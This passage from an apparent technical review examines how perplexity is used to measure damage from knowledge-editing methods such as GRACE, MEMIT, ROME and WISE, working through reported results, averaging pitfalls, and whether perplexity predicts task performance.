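Defer's perplexity on the edited sentences was 133.3, almost the same as before editing. So Defer barely affected the biographies, even the sentences it was meant to edit, but had a huge effect on web text, which it was supposed to leave alone.

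Defer has a single-layer gate that determines when to keep the original output, and a single-layer network that supplies replacements. Both train together on the edits as they arrive, using the ordinary fine-tuning loss.

This design suggests an explanation, though the experiment did not test it. It would be hard for one small network to supply replacement outputs that produce hundreds of different long sentences, so using it may often have increased the loss. Training could then reduce the loss by adjusting the gate to keep the original output on biographies, which would be easy to recognise because every prompt opens with "This is a Wikipedia passage about". But Defer's editing data included no ordinary web text, so neither the gate nor the replacement network was trained on it. If the gate sent web text to the replacement network, the output could easily be nonsense.

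Recording how often the gate used the replacement on each of the three sets would test this explanation directly. If it is correct, the already-correct set could not have revealed the problem, no matter how many sentences the set contained, because they all resemble the text on which the gate had learned not to use the replacement.

### Damage that only one of the sets can show

The upstream set has the opposite weakness. Suppose that 1% of its sentences are biographical and start at the average perplexity, and that an editor multiplies perplexity on every biography by ten. The upstream score would rise from 15.98 to 17.42, or 9%, while ARR would rise tenfold. The 9% increase would be easy to dismiss because it is much smaller than ROME's 89%.

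Sentences the model already got right are most useful for testing editors that act only on inputs resembling past edits. GRACE applies a stored edit only when an input's activation is close to a stored one, and web text rarely is. An accurate sentence from an edited biography is a harder test because its prompt may share most of its words with an edit's prompt.

The set can also make an editor look better than it is, because edits can teach the model something about the test sentences. MELO, Yu and colleagues' method, attaches small trainable blocks to a frozen model and uses an index of past edits to choose which block to switch on. In the same experiment on GPT2-XL, its ARR was 2.66, less than a third of the 8.7 reported before editing. Yu and colleagues describe this as retaining performance on the originally accurate inputs.

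A fall that large means the model now predicts these sentences very differently, so it is not retention in the strict sense. One possible cause is the overlap between the two sets. If MELO's training loss covered the prompts as well as the targets, MELO trained again on many of the accurate sentences. Another possible cause is that MELO's index matched accurate sentences to edits about the same person, so blocks trained on Wikipedia's account of that person were active when the model predicted those sentences.

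A fall in ARR means the model predicts these true sentences better, but it may also hide some damage if the gain from learning their style or subject is larger than the loss. It also gives no reason to expect that the model has improved, or even held steady, on other text. MELO's upstream perplexity rose slightly, from 15.98 to 17.45.

### The same scores under other names

Other papers' tables reprint Hartvigsen and colleagues' results, some under different labels. Yu and colleagues list the scores 8,183.7, 133.3 and 10.04 as SERAC's, but they exactly match those of Defer, an adaptation of SERAC. A reader of that table would conclude that SERAC itself had ruined the model's handling of web text.

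Luo and colleagues repeat the SERAC label and also swap the headings for the upstream and edited sentences. Their table therefore appears to give GRACE a perplexity of 7.14 on the upstream set and 15.84 on the edits, the reverse of the original result. For their own method, SoLA, the table lists 1.01 under TRR, the upstream heading. A model with that perplexity would predict arbitrary web text almost perfectly, so the figure must belong to the edits. With the headings corrected, SoLA's perplexity was 15.15 on the upstream set, 1.01 on the edits and 7.35 on the sentences the model already got right.

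### A shorter version on Llama 2

Yao and colleagues kept the three-set design to test their editor, SCEN, which trains a small expert network for each edit and a single neuron that decides when to use it. They trained Llama 2 on the biography data plus 200 OpenWebText samples, then applied only the first 200 edits. The retention tests used the 516 accurate sentences and 200 OpenWebText samples. These appear to be the same 200 samples used in training, since the counts match. If so, neither retention test used held-out text.

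These are the perplexities for the 7-billion-parameter model:

| Method | Edited sentences | Already-correct sentences | OpenWebText |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 1.25 | 2.58 | 5.31 |
| MEND | 19.3 | 2.33 | 4.82 |
| SERAC | 20.6 | 2.31 | 4.79 |
| GRACE | 3.67 | 2.31 | 4.79 |
| SCEN | 2.93 | 2.28 | 4.82 |

The comparison has no row for the unedited model, but SERAC and GRACE give the same perplexities on the two retention sets, 2.31 and 4.79. This suggests that neither method changed anything there and that these were the starting values. If so, fine-tuning raised perplexity by about 12% on the accurate sentences and 11% on web text.

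That is far smaller than the 12-fold and 91-fold rises on GPT2-XL. The shorter sequence is an obvious reason, but the base model and the fine-tuning settings also differed, so we can't tell from these two experiments how harm grows with the number of edits.

Yao and colleagues rank the methods by the average of the three perplexities. On the 7-billion-parameter model, fine-tuning comes first with 3.04, ahead of SCEN with 3.34, even though it did the most damage on both retention sets. Its perplexity is 1.68 lower than SCEN's on the edited sentences, which outweighs being 0.30 and 0.49 higher on the retention sets. On the 13-billion-parameter model, where fine-tuning's perplexity on web text was 5.94 and SCEN's was 4.70, SCEN comes first.

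### WISE and MEMOIR drop the already-correct set

In the WISE experiments, Wang and colleagues used the same biographies but changed the test more. They estimated that fine-tuning on the longest items would take about 100 gigabytes of graphics memory, more than their hardware had, so they removed everything over 254 tokens. Of the 906 edits left, they reserved 306 to train MEND and tested all methods on the other 600.

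They also replaced the two retention sets with a single locality score on passages from RedPajama. The paper describes perplexity as the locality measure for this dataset, but the reported scores run from 0 to 1 with higher values better, so they are presumably the share of outputs that stayed the same, as in the paper's other experiments.

After 600 edits to LLaMA-2-7B, WISE had an edit perplexity of 3.12 and a locality of 0.99. GRACE had an edit perplexity of 9.34 and a locality of 1.00. Fine-tuning with a penalty on changing important weights had a good edit perplexity of 4.56, but its locality was 0.24.

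Wang and colleagues used this version in the MEMOIR experiments on LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B. MEMOIR stores each edit in its own subset of an added weight matrix and uses the matrix only when an input's activation pattern resembles that of a past edit. After 600 edits, edit perplexity was 1.25 on LLaMA-3 and 1.22 on Mistral, and locality was 1.00 on both.

Both papers tested Defer again, and their results show how much its behaviour depends on the set-up:

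| Experiment | Model | Edits | Perplexity on edited sentences | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | GPT2-XL | 1,392 | 132.7 before, 133.3 after | perplexity up 512-fold |
| WISE | LLaMA-2-7B | 600 | 27.4 before, 19.16 after | locality 0.12 |
| WISE | Mistral-7B | 600 | 19.4 before, 24.16 after | locality 0.13 |
| MEMOIR | Mistral-7B | 600 | 32.2 after | locality 1.00 |
| MEMOIR | LLaMA-3-8B | 600 | 68.5 after | locality 1.00 |

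WISE and MEMOIR both tested Defer on Mistral-7B, but WISE reports a locality of 0.13 and MEMOIR reports 1.00. The WISE results are consistent with the idea that Defer's gate can fail on unrelated web text, while in the MEMOIR experiments the gate apparently passed such text to the original model. Defer's 512-fold rise is therefore good evidence that ARR can miss severe damage, but poor evidence about gated editors in general.

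Neither paper uses an already-correct set, so neither shows what happened to the accurate sentences in the edited biographies. This matters particularly for WISE and MEMOIR, because both switch on their added memory when an input resembles an edit. RedPajama passages are easy to tell apart from biography prompts. In one example, the WISE paper pairs an edit about a nineteenth-century anatomist with a passage about someone woken by crashing noises. A locality of 1.00 on such text suggests that the edits do little harm in ordinary use, but an accurate sentence about the anatomist would be much more likely to activate the memory by mistake.

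AlphaEdit's results on Mistral suggest that damage can concentrate near the edits. After 600 edits, locality was still 0.88, meaning most outputs on unrelated text had not changed. But perplexity on the edited biography sentences had reached 170, almost nine times the 19.4 that the WISE paper reports for unedited Mistral. Measuring perplexity on the already accurate sentences would have shown whether the model got worse at those too.

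*REPAIR* (2025) uses perplexity on a hallucination dataset to score the edits themselves, which corresponds to ERR rather than ARR. It treats lower perplexity as a sign of fewer hallucinations.

### The three-set test in 2026

Luo and colleagues extended Hartvigsen and colleagues' design to newer models. Besides the original biographies, they used UniEdit, which covers 25 domains of general knowledge, and WikiBigEdit, Thede and colleagues' collection of real Wikidata changes. Both have an edit set, an upstream set, and a retention set, which serves as the already-correct set. SoLA gives each edit its own small module and a fixed key that determines when to use it.

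These are some of the perplexities on LLaMA-3-8B:

| Method | UniEdit: upstream (TRR) | UniEdit: retention (ARR) | WikiBigEdit: upstream (TRR) | WikiBigEdit: retention (ARR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning with a penalty on important weights | 1,134 | 22.08 | 251,117 | 4.93 |
| Fine-tuning with replay of past edits | 982 | 29.79 | 74,384 | 1.52 |
| GRACE | 244 | 89 | 216 | 58 |
| SoLA | 144 | 66 | 162 | 44 |

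The two scores give opposite rankings. The fine-tuning methods look best on the retention sets and are by far the worst on the upstream sets. The highest upstream perplexity, 251,117, is worse than guessing uniformly over LLaMA-3's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. The pattern is the same on DeepSeek-R1-8B and Qwen2-7B.

Luo and colleagues attribute this to overfitting on the edited data. The retention items presumably resemble the edits closely enough that overfitting to the edits also improves the model's predictions on the retention items. In Hartvigsen and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, fine-tuning raised ARR 12-fold, probably because GPT2-XL had already trained on the accurate sentences. Further training on biographies could therefore do little to improve its predictions of those sentences but could easily make them worse.

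The new comparison again lacks a row for the unedited models, so the absolute scores are hard to interpret. GRACE and SERAC have nearly the same retention scores on LLaMA-3 (89 and 93 on UniEdit, 58 and 59 on WikiBigEdit), and the unedited model probably scored about the same. If so, SoLA also improved on the starting values, and the retention set measured both how much the model learned about this kind of text from each editor and how much it lost.

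## What a change in perplexity can hide

A single perplexity score combines what a model gained from an edit with what it lost. It also averages over thousands of tokens, most of which carry no factual information. Depending on how researchers take that average, the score can hide damage or make a few bad sentences look like widespread damage.

### One lost fact in a long text

Take a 20-token sentence in which one token carries the fact, such as the name of a prime minister. Before an edit to something else, the model gives that token a probability of 0.6. Afterwards it gives 0.01, and the other 19 probabilities stay the same. For practical purposes the model has lost the fact, but the sentence's perplexity rises by a factor of only

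$$\left(\frac{0.6}{0.01}\right)^{1/20}=60^{1/20}\approx 1.23,$$

or 23%.

If the sentence is one of 1,000 similar ones in a test set, and the edit destroys five facts in this way, the perplexity of the whole set rises by a factor of $60^{5/20{,}000}\approx 1.001$. Starting from 15.98, the initial value in the GRACE experiment, it becomes about 16.00. Hardly anyone would report that as damage. GRACE's upstream score fell by several times that amount. A larger test set would not make the rise bigger, because the edit would still damage one sentence in 200.

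Perplexity can also rise a good deal when no answer has changed. Suppose an edit lowers the probability of every correct token by a tenth, for example from 0.60 to 0.54. Perplexity rises by 11%, about a hundred times the effect of the five lost facts. But the model may rank the same token first at every position, and if it always outputs the top-ranked token, its output will be identical.

### Averaging sentences or pooling tokens

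The 16.00 is a pooled perplexity, computed by averaging the negative log-probabilities of all the tokens and exponentiating once. Another method is to compute a perplexity for each sentence and take the mean. Both methods give 16.00 for the five lost facts, but they give different results when the model predicts one sentence much worse than the others.

Suppose 999 sentences have a perplexity of 16 and one of the same length has a perplexity of a million. The two averages are

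$$\frac{999\times 16+1{,}000{,}000}{1{,}000}\approx 1{,}016
\qquad\text{and}\qquad
\exp\!\left(\frac{999\ln 16+\ln 1{,}000{,}000}{1{,}000}\right)\approx 16.2.$$

Standard software averages perplexity in different ways, even within Hugging Face, the company whose tools most researchers on open models rely on. The sample code in its *Transformers documentation* pools tokens, while its *Perplexity Metric*, part of a separate evaluation library, returns the mean of the texts' perplexities. The metric's worked example gives GPT-2 a score of 576.76 on the first ten lines of a Wikipedia test set, with blank lines removed. A pooled calculation in another package, *dmx perplexity*, gives 46.06 on the same ten lines for DistilGPT-2, a smaller model that should do worse. The two programs also handle context differently, so averaging probably explains only part of the gap.

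The TRR formula in the GRACE paper averages a score over test items, so for text it appears to be a mean of sentence perplexities. The public code nearly confirms this reading. *main.py*, the script that runs the experiments, pools the tokens in each batch of texts to compute one perplexity, then takes the plain mean over batches. With one sentence per batch, the example above still gives 1,016. With ten per batch, the batch containing the bad sentence and nine good ones has a perplexity of about 48, and the overall mean is 16.3. People usually choose a batch size to suit their hardware, and here that choice could change the result sixtyfold.

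This matters when interpreting very large scores, such as the upstream perplexity of 8,183.7 that Defer reached on 1,000 sentences. If each sentence was its own batch, eight sentences with a perplexity of one million would account for nearly all of that mean, even if the other 992 stayed at 16. The pooled perplexity would then be about 17.5. But the same mean could also result from the model becoming very bad at predicting every sentence. The mean shows that the model did very badly on some of the text, but not on how much of it. The median sentence perplexity and the share of sentences whose perplexity at least doubled would show that.

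The script also drops any score that is not a valid number. This is harmless when a text is too short to score, but if an edited model's arithmetic produces invalid numbers on a passage, the average leaves out the model's worst failure.

The script also tokenizes the already-correct sentences with a "test" option before editing but without it afterwards, whereas it uses the option both times for the web text. If the option changes which tokens count towards the score, the starting perplexity of 8.7 is not comparable with the final values. That could explain why Defer, the memory network and GRACE have nearly equal final scores.

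### Three measurements with the same name

In all these examples, perplexity measures how well the edited model predicts a fixed text that somebody else wrote, as it usually does in tests of retention. Hugging Face's *Metric Card for Perplexity* describes perplexity as a way to evaluate how well a model has learned the distribution of its training text. A rise after an edit suggests that the model has lost some of what it learned.

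A second measurement, the edited model's perplexity on its own output, mostly reflects the model's confidence. A model that writes that the Louvre is in Rome will still have low perplexity if it gives those words high probability.

For the third, the edited model writes a text and a different model scores it. EasyEdit, a widely used toolkit for model editing, includes a function for this, described in *perplexity.py* as perplexity "measured on a reference model". Qi, Yang and colleagues (2024) use the unedited model as the reference in *In-Context Editing*. They reason that if the original model was well trained, its perplexity on the edited model's output reflects both the quality of the language and how far the edited model has drifted.

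The third measurement can't replace the first. It covers only what the edited model happened to write, so a forgotten fact affects it only if that fact comes up. A low value also doesn't mean that the output is true. A familiar falsehood may be easier for the reference model to predict than an unfamiliar truth, as is the case when an edit has replaced an outdated fact.

Text length can also distort the score. The first token has no context to predict it from, so a text of $N$ tokens yields $N-1$ log-probabilities. EasyEdit's function adds these up but divides by $N$. A 100-token text with a true perplexity of 20 scores 19.4, and a ten-token text scores 14.8. An edited model that stops early would look more fluent than one that finishes its answer. The calculation in Hugging Face's documentation corrects for the missing token.

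### Why repetitive output can score well

A damaged model often repeats itself. Neither of the measurements on generated text reliably catches this, because language models are good at continuing a pattern already in their context. Suppose an output consists of one sentence with a perplexity of 16, followed by nine exact copies, and the scoring model gives each token in the copies a probability of 0.95. The perplexity of the whole output is 1.38, far lower than ordinary prose would get.

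Editing papers often include a separate score, called fluency, that is supposed to detect repetition. It uses n-grams, which are runs of $n$ consecutive words. If $f_n(x)$ is the share of an output's n-grams that are the particular n-gram $x$, fluency is a weighted sum of the entropies for pairs and triples:

$$\mathrm{Fluency}=-\sum_{n=2}^{3}w_n\sum_{x}f_n(x)\log f_n(x).$$

Entropy is high when an output contains many different n-grams that occur about equally often. The output "the the the" contains only one distinct word pair, so its word-pair entropy is zero.

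Qi and colleagues object that fluency does not penalise meaningless sentences or long repeated patterns. A 50-word passage printed over and over contains about 50 different word pairs in roughly equal shares, so its pair entropy is about $\log_2 50$, or 5.6 bits, whether the model prints it twice or a hundred times. A string of random words scores even higher because it hardly ever repeats a pair.

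Their examples show this failure. When the question is who heads the United States government, one output gives the answer directly, while another first restates the question several times in different words. Their fluency scores are almost the same, 538.34 and 538.89. In a second pair, one output gives the location of Google's headquarters and stops, while the other gives it twice and then continues with a fragment of Java code. The worse output has the higher fluency score, 572.03 against 527.31.

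Qi and colleagues add perplexity under the unedited model to catch such cases, but a new fact is itself surprising to that model. To allow for this, they divide the perplexity of what comes after the new answer by the perplexity of the prompt and answer together:

$$\mathrm{PPL}_r=\frac{\mathrm{PPL}(x\mid q,x^*)}{\mathrm{PPL}(q,x^*)}.$$

Here $q$ is the prompt, $x^*$ the new answer and $x$ the text that follows. For a given edit, the denominator is the same whichever editor made the change, so the ratio compares editors fairly. It is less suitable for comparing datasets, because the denominator depends on how surprising the edit is. A continuation with a perplexity of 20 gets a ratio of 2 after an unsurprising edit with a perplexity of 10, but 0.5 after a bizarre edit with a perplexity of 40.

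The ratio separates both pairs of examples (6.08 against 52.03 for the first, and 3.06 against 39.72 for the second). It also separates editing methods that fluency scores can't. Qi and colleagues inserted recent Wikidata facts into Llama2-7b-chat with ROME and with their own method, ICE, which trains the model to respond as it would if the new fact were in its prompt. The fluency scores differ by less than 1% (581.00 for ROME and 585.58 for ICE), but the ratio is 107.47 for ROME and 34.08 for ICE.

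Exact repetition remains a problem because a loop lowers the numerator. This could explain some of the paper's own results. Qi and colleagues compared versions of ICE whose training target updates as the model changes with versions whose target stays fixed. On both datasets, the updating versions had lower ratios but also less varied n-grams. On zsRE, the version closest to ordinary fine-tuning had the best ratio (6.90) but the lowest fluency (544.55), and Qi and colleagues judged it the worst of the four overall.

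They take the lower ratios as a sign of more natural text and show one example in which the updating target suppressed a repeated token. They may be right, but more repetition would produce the same combination of scores. Someone would have to read a sample of the outputs to tell which explanation is correct.

The ratio was also very sensitive to the weight on ICE's extra loss term. On zsRE, it was 281 with a weight of 0.8, 15.5 with 1.0 and 324 with 1.2, although edit success stayed above 99.8%. A few extreme outputs could cause jumps like these in a mean, as in the example with one sentence at a million.

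### Predicting a text and writing one

A model predicting a fixed text is given the correct earlier tokens at every step, however badly it predicted them. When it generates an answer, the context includes the tokens it has already produced, so an early mistake can lead to more mistakes later in the answer.

Small changes in perplexity can mean large changes in what a model writes. Suppose a model gives each token of a 100-token passage a probability of 0.99. If it samples from these probabilities, it reproduces the exact passage about 37% of the time, since $0.99^{100}\approx 0.37$. If an edit lowers each probability to 0.98, perplexity rises by 1%, but the chance of an exact reproduction falls to 13%. This matters more for a poem or a piece of code than for most facts, which a model can word in many ways.

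The same gap affects scores for the edits themselves. According to ZJUNLP's *Evaluate*, a documentation page for EasyEdit, the toolkit finds the most probable token at each position and computes the share that match the correct answer. If the toolkit supplies the correct earlier tokens as context, a model that still answers "Theresa May" could get half marks for "Boris Johnson", because "Johnson" is easy to guess after "Boris".

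Hartvigsen and colleagues' biography experiment also scores only supplied sentences. GRACE's low perplexity on the edited sentences means that, on average, the model assigns high probability to the next word of Wikipedia's text when given the preceding words. It doesn't measure what the model would write about Bon Jovi on its own.

### Tokenizers and context windows

Models split text into tokens in different ways, and perplexity is an average per token. Suppose two models each give a sentence a total probability of $2^{-40}$. If one splits the sentence into 10 tokens and the other into 20, their perplexities are $2^4=16$ and $2^2=4$. The second model looks four times better, although both predicted the sentence equally well.

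The percentage change in perplexity also depends on the tokenizer. A lost fact that raises the perplexity of a 20-token sentence by 23% would raise it by 51% if the tokenizer had split the same sentence into ten tokens. Percentage rises on GPT2-XL and Llama 2, which use different tokenizers, are therefore not on the same scale. Researchers can compare scores across models if they divide the total log-probability by the number of characters or bytes instead of tokens.

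An edit normally leaves the tokenizer alone, so tokenization doesn't distort a comparison of one model before and after. But the rest of the set-up must also stay the same. Models can read a limited amount of text at a time, so software cuts long documents into windows. If the windows don't overlap, the tokens at the start of each one have little context and are harder to predict. In Hugging Face's documentation, the same model on the same text has a perplexity of 19.44 without overlap and 16.44 with it. That 15% difference would be a large effect in many editing experiments.

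### Why perplexity can fall after an edit

In the 20-token sentence, suppose the fact token again falls from 0.6 to 0.01, but the other 19 tokens rise from 0.20 to 0.25 because the edit has taught the model something about this style of writing. The perplexity falls slightly, from 4.73 to 4.70, even though the model has lost the fact. A similar effect may explain MELO's large improvement on accurate biography sentences.

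A model can also improve its perplexity by becoming less confident. Suppose a model faces a series of two-way choices and gives its preferred option a probability of 0.99 each time, but is right only 80% of the time. Its perplexity is 2.53. If an edit lowers that probability to 0.80, perplexity drops to 1.65, even though the model makes the same choices and has gained no knowledge.

A small fall in perplexity may come from a single sentence rather than a general change in the model. GRACE's upstream perplexity fell from 15.98 to 15.84, a drop of 0.14 in a mean over 1,000 sentences. If the code scored each sentence separately, one sentence falling from 340 to 200 would be enough to produce that drop.

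In a long sequence of edits, one of the fine-tuning methods that Qi and colleagues compared had a very low perplexity ratio. They call this result "not meaningful" because the method had mostly failed to insert the new facts, and inserting them would typically have raised the ratio.

### Counting damaged tokens

Most of these problems come from the averaging, and the data needed to avoid them already exists whenever someone computes a perplexity. For each token $x_t$, let $p_0$ be its probability under the unedited model and $p_e$ its probability under the edited one, given the same preceding text. The loss on that token is

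$$d_t=\log p_0(x_t\mid x_{<t})-\log p_e(x_t\mid x_{<t}).$$

The mean of $d_t$ over the test set is the logarithm of the ratio between the two pooled perplexities. Reporting only perplexity therefore omits everything about $d_t$ except its mean. Researchers could also report its largest values, or the share of tokens whose probability fell at least tenfold.

A tenfold fall in a token's probability from 0.001 to 0.0001 matters little, because the token was already very unlikely before the edit. It would be more useful to count the tokens whose probability was at least 0.5 before the edit and is below 0.1 after it. These cut-offs are arbitrary, so researchers should fix them before looking at the results.

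It also helps to mark in advance which tokens carry facts, such as names, dates and quantities, and to score them separately. In the example with 1,000 sentences, an edit that destroys five facts raises the perplexity of the fact tokens from 1.67 to 1.70. That 2% rise is larger than the 0.1% rise for the full text but still easy to overlook, so it is also worth reporting that five of the 1,000 facts are gone, which a reader can then look up.

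Some current software makes it fairly easy to measure perplexity on selected tokens. *Perplexity*, a documentation page for the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect testing framework, describes two scorers. One covers every token in a text, and the other covers only the target tokens at the end, given the prompt before them. To use the second on a fact in the middle of a sentence, a researcher would cut the sentence off just after the fact.

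For answers of several tokens, the probability of the whole answer is a better figure to report than perplexity, which averages over the tokens and can understate a large drop in one of them. If an edit cuts the probability of "Theresa" from 0.6 to 0.01 but "May" remains nearly certain after "Theresa", the perplexity of the two-token answer rises about eightfold, while the probability of the whole answer falls sixtyfold.

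Some recent editing research examines effects at a finer level than whole texts. *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, checks other contexts that call for the tokens the edit suppressed. That kind of edit puts these tokens most at risk, but they would make up only a tiny part of an average over ordinary text.

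## Does perplexity on ordinary text predict performance on tasks?

People who edit a model mostly care how well it performs tasks such as answering questions or writing code. Running a full set of benchmarks after every edit is slow, while computing perplexity on a few sentences takes seconds. If higher perplexity on ordinary text reliably predicted worse task scores, researchers could check perplexity after each edit and run the benchmarks only when it rose.

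*The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) is the main test of whether perplexity predicts task performance. It found that perplexity is good at detecting collapse, which is damage so severe that an edited model falls to about chance level on ordinary tasks. Its results, and later ones, suggest that perplexity is a poor guide to smaller drops in performance.

### Twenty-three levels of damage

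Yang and colleagues first built ME-PPL, a standard text for measuring perplexity. It has 10,000 English sentences, averaging about 23 words, from seven sources commonly used to train language models. Half the sentences come from OpenWebText and a quarter from C4, another collection of web pages. They also made versions with 1,000 and 50 sentences, and report that the size of the set made almost no difference to the correlations they found.

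They then deliberately damaged GPT-2-XL, GPT-J and Llama2-7b, making 23 edited versions of each model with different perplexities. Twenty were spaced as evenly as possible between the unedited model's perplexity and 1,000, and the other three were at about 5,000, 10,000 and 50,000. They used whatever edits produced the perplexity they wanted. For example, a single ROME edit took Llama2-7b to 9,613, while 18 fine-tuning edits in a row took it to 97.

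All the versions were tested on PIQA (two-choice questions about everyday physics), Hellaswag (choosing the best of four endings to a passage) and LAMBADA (predicting a passage's last word). The Llama2-7b versions were also tested on NQ, the reading-comprehension test SQuAD 2.0, and four of the 57 subjects in MMLU. On every task, models with higher perplexity tended to score lower, and every rank correlation had a p-value below 0.01. The correlations were weaker for NQ and SQuAD 2.0, where scores reached their minimum early and could not drop further.

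### Single edits that broke a model

Yang and colleagues next looked for individual edits that cause collapse, which they defined as a perplexity above 1,000. They applied edits from zsRE and CounterFact, each to a fresh copy of the model, using fine-tuning, MEND, ROME and MEMIT. Even though they measured perplexity on only 50 sentences, the experiments took about 43 days on one GPU.

Only ROME with CounterFact caused collapse. It did so in 77 cases for GPT-2-XL, 85 for GPT-J and 21 for Llama2-7b. Even the highest of these counts is only 0.4% of CounterFact's 21,919 edits, so an average over the whole dataset could easily hide them. This table shows the worst version of each model, with task accuracy in per cent before and after the edit:

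| Model | Perplexity | PIQA (chance 50) | Hellaswag (chance 25) | LAMBADA (chance 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-XL | 68 → 179,838 | 70.8 → 52.7 | 40.0 → 25.7 | 44.6 → 0.0 |
| GPT-J | 50 → 184,391 | 75.4 → 51.9 | 49.5 → 26.2 | 61.4 → 0.0 |
| Llama2-7b | 37 → 7,751 | 78.5 → 50.9 | 57.1 → 26.1 | 68.1 → 0.1 |

All three models scored near chance. Llama2-7b did as badly at a perplexity of 7,751 as GPT-J did at 184,391, so beyond some point higher perplexity no longer predicts worse task performance.

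These results are better evidence that a very high perplexity means real damage than that a low one means little damage. Yang and colleagues ran the benchmarks only on the models with the highest perplexity, which were the top 30 versions of GPT-J in a pilot study and the top version of each model here. They would not have picked a model that had lost many abilities but had a perplexity of 200, so the number of edits that ruined task performance could be higher than 77, 85 and 21.

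### Hard and normal edits in sequence

The collapses involved 107 different edits, which Yang and colleagues collected in a dataset called HardCF. They applied these edits one after another to each model, and did the same with 107 normal edits chosen at random from the rest of CounterFact.

On the hard edits, ten of the twelve combinations of editor and model collapsed, all within 60 edits. The two exceptions were fine-tuning on GPT-J and MEMIT on GPT-2-XL. Fine-tuning raised GPT-J's perplexity more than fivefold, from 50 to 269, but this was below the threshold for collapse. MEMIT left GPT-2-XL with a perplexity of only 72.9, but just 23 of the 107 edits worked.

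These are the results for Llama2-7b, with task scores in per cent:

| Edits | Perplexity | PIQA | MMLU (4 subjects) | LAMBADA | NQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.25 | 78.5 | 36.9 | 68.1 | 18.6 |
| Normal, fine-tuning | 2,170 | 57.6 | 27.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Normal, MEND | 44,600 | 51.6 | 25.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Normal, ROME | 37.5 | 78.0 | 36.8 | 67.3 | 17.3 |
| Normal, MEMIT | 99.8 | 70.7 | 28.3 | 49.2 | 1.2 |
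| Hard, ROME | 119 billion | 54.0 | 25.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Hard, MEMIT | 68,500 | 52.6 | 24.7 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

Fine-tuning and MEND did about as badly on the hard edits as on the normal ones.

Yang and colleagues built a harder test for future editors by having GPT-3.5 write more edits in the style of the hard cases, such as one that makes Gates the founder of Tesla. They kept the 469 that pushed GPT-2-XL's perplexity above 1,000 after a single ROME edit and named the set HardEdit. When applied one after another, these edits caused severe damage in nearly every combination of editor and model. The exception was again MEMIT on GPT-2-XL, where perplexity peaked at 545 but only about 1.3% of the edits succeeded. HardEdit is useful for finding an editor's worst case, but it can't be used to estimate how often such cases come up in practice, because its edits were chosen for the damage they caused.

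### Damage well below the threshold

Yang and colleagues recommend perplexity for detecting drastic changes in an edited model, and say they don't intend it as a precise measure for comparing the capabilities of different models. Their experimental design supports only the first use.

Llama2-7b starts at a perplexity of 37. Twenty levels spaced evenly from there to 1,000 would be about 50 apart, so the second-lowest would be more than double the starting value. But competing editors often differ by much less. In the GRACE experiment, ROME raised upstream perplexity by 89%, and several methods that looked safe changed it by only a few per cent. Yang and colleagues' 23 levels contain almost no information about changes this small.

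A strong rank correlation does not fill the gap. Spearman's correlation, the one they used, depends on the difference $d$ between each model's rank on one measure and its rank on the other:

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

If perplexity ranked the 18 most damaged of the 23 models correctly but the five least damaged in exactly reverse order, $\sum d^2$ would be 40 and the correlation would still have a magnitude of 0.98. A near-perfect correlation across all 23 models therefore doesn't show that perplexity is useful for choosing among the mildly damaged ones.

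Even on normal edits, a model can lose much of its task performance while its perplexity stays far below the collapse threshold. After 107 MEMIT edits, Llama2-7b's perplexity was 99.8, a tenth of the threshold, but its score on NQ had fallen from 18.6% to 1.2%, and on MMLU it had lost almost three-quarters of its margin over guessing. Yang and colleagues describe MEMIT as preserving the model's capabilities on these edits. But NQ is the closest of these tasks to a test of factual knowledge, so for most purposes this is serious damage. The 2.7-fold rise in perplexity was a warning sign, but a fixed threshold of 1,000 would have missed it.

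After the ROME edits, the NQ score fell from 18.6% to 17.3%, while perplexity rose by less than 1%. Some of the drop in NQ may be noise, and the rise in perplexity may be inexact because the paper gives the same starting value for its 50-sentence and 1,000-sentence tests.

### The same perplexity after different edits

*Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (Anand, September 2026) gives results in the range that Yang and colleagues mostly skipped. It lists both perplexity and MMLU accuracy for many edited versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The editors were MEMIT, AlphaEdit and two settings of LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training small added matrices instead of the full weights. For comparison, Anand also added random noise to the weights, and ran some of the editors with shuffled answers, so that each fact received another fact's answer.

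| Version of Qwen (1,000 edits) | Perplexity | MMLU, % (chance 25) |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 9.80 | 62.75 |
| MEMIT | 11.49 | 60.50 |
| MEMIT, shuffled answers | 14.65 | 28.25 |
| Strongest random noise (no edits) | 25.97 | 37.25 |
| LoRA, cautious setting | 28.96 | 62.75 |
| AlphaEdit | 30.70 | 27.50 |
| LoRA, aggressive setting | 39.23 | 61.00 |
| LoRA, shuffled answers | 237.81 | 38.75 |

AlphaEdit and the cautious LoRA have nearly the same perplexity, but one scores near chance and the other is as accurate as before. MEMIT with shuffled answers has half their perplexity and also scores near chance. No perplexity threshold could separate the good models from the bad ones in this table, and a threshold of 1,000 would pass them all.

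Perplexity predicts MMLU accuracy much better if we leave out LoRA and the shuffled answers. Among the remaining versions, accuracy is about 56% to 58% at a perplexity of 12, about 52% at 15.5, 37% at 26, and close to chance from 31 upwards. A rise of about a fifth in perplexity went with a loss of five to seven points. The scores are all multiples of 0.25%, which suggests a test of only 400 questions, so differences of two or three points mean little. Still, the relationship is fairly consistent, which suggests that perplexity can be informative even at low levels if the type of damage stays the same.

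LoRA is an exception to the pattern, possibly because it changes the model's style. Training on a thousand short factual statements could make a model assign higher probability to such statements in every context, which would raise its perplexity on ordinary prose without changing its answers to four-option multiple-choice questions.

The cautious LoRA edits harmed the model despite its perfect MMLU score. Anand also tested how well each model answered questions about unedited facts when given a correct document, an outdated one and a deliberately misleading one. Accuracy fell from 59.2% for the unedited model to 47.1% after the cautious LoRA edits, so the rise in perplexity correctly indicated harm. But MEMIT did slightly worse, at 45.4%, with a perplexity only 17% above the starting value. Neither perplexity nor MMLU would have predicted both results.

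### High CommonsenseQA scores from a model that can't write

The best-known counterexample comes from Lin, Beigi and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Dual Facets*. They made 100 sequential edits to LLaMA-2-7B with ROME, using questions from zsRE, and varied which layers they edited. They measured the damage to the model's language by computing the perplexity of the edited model's answers to CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five options each.

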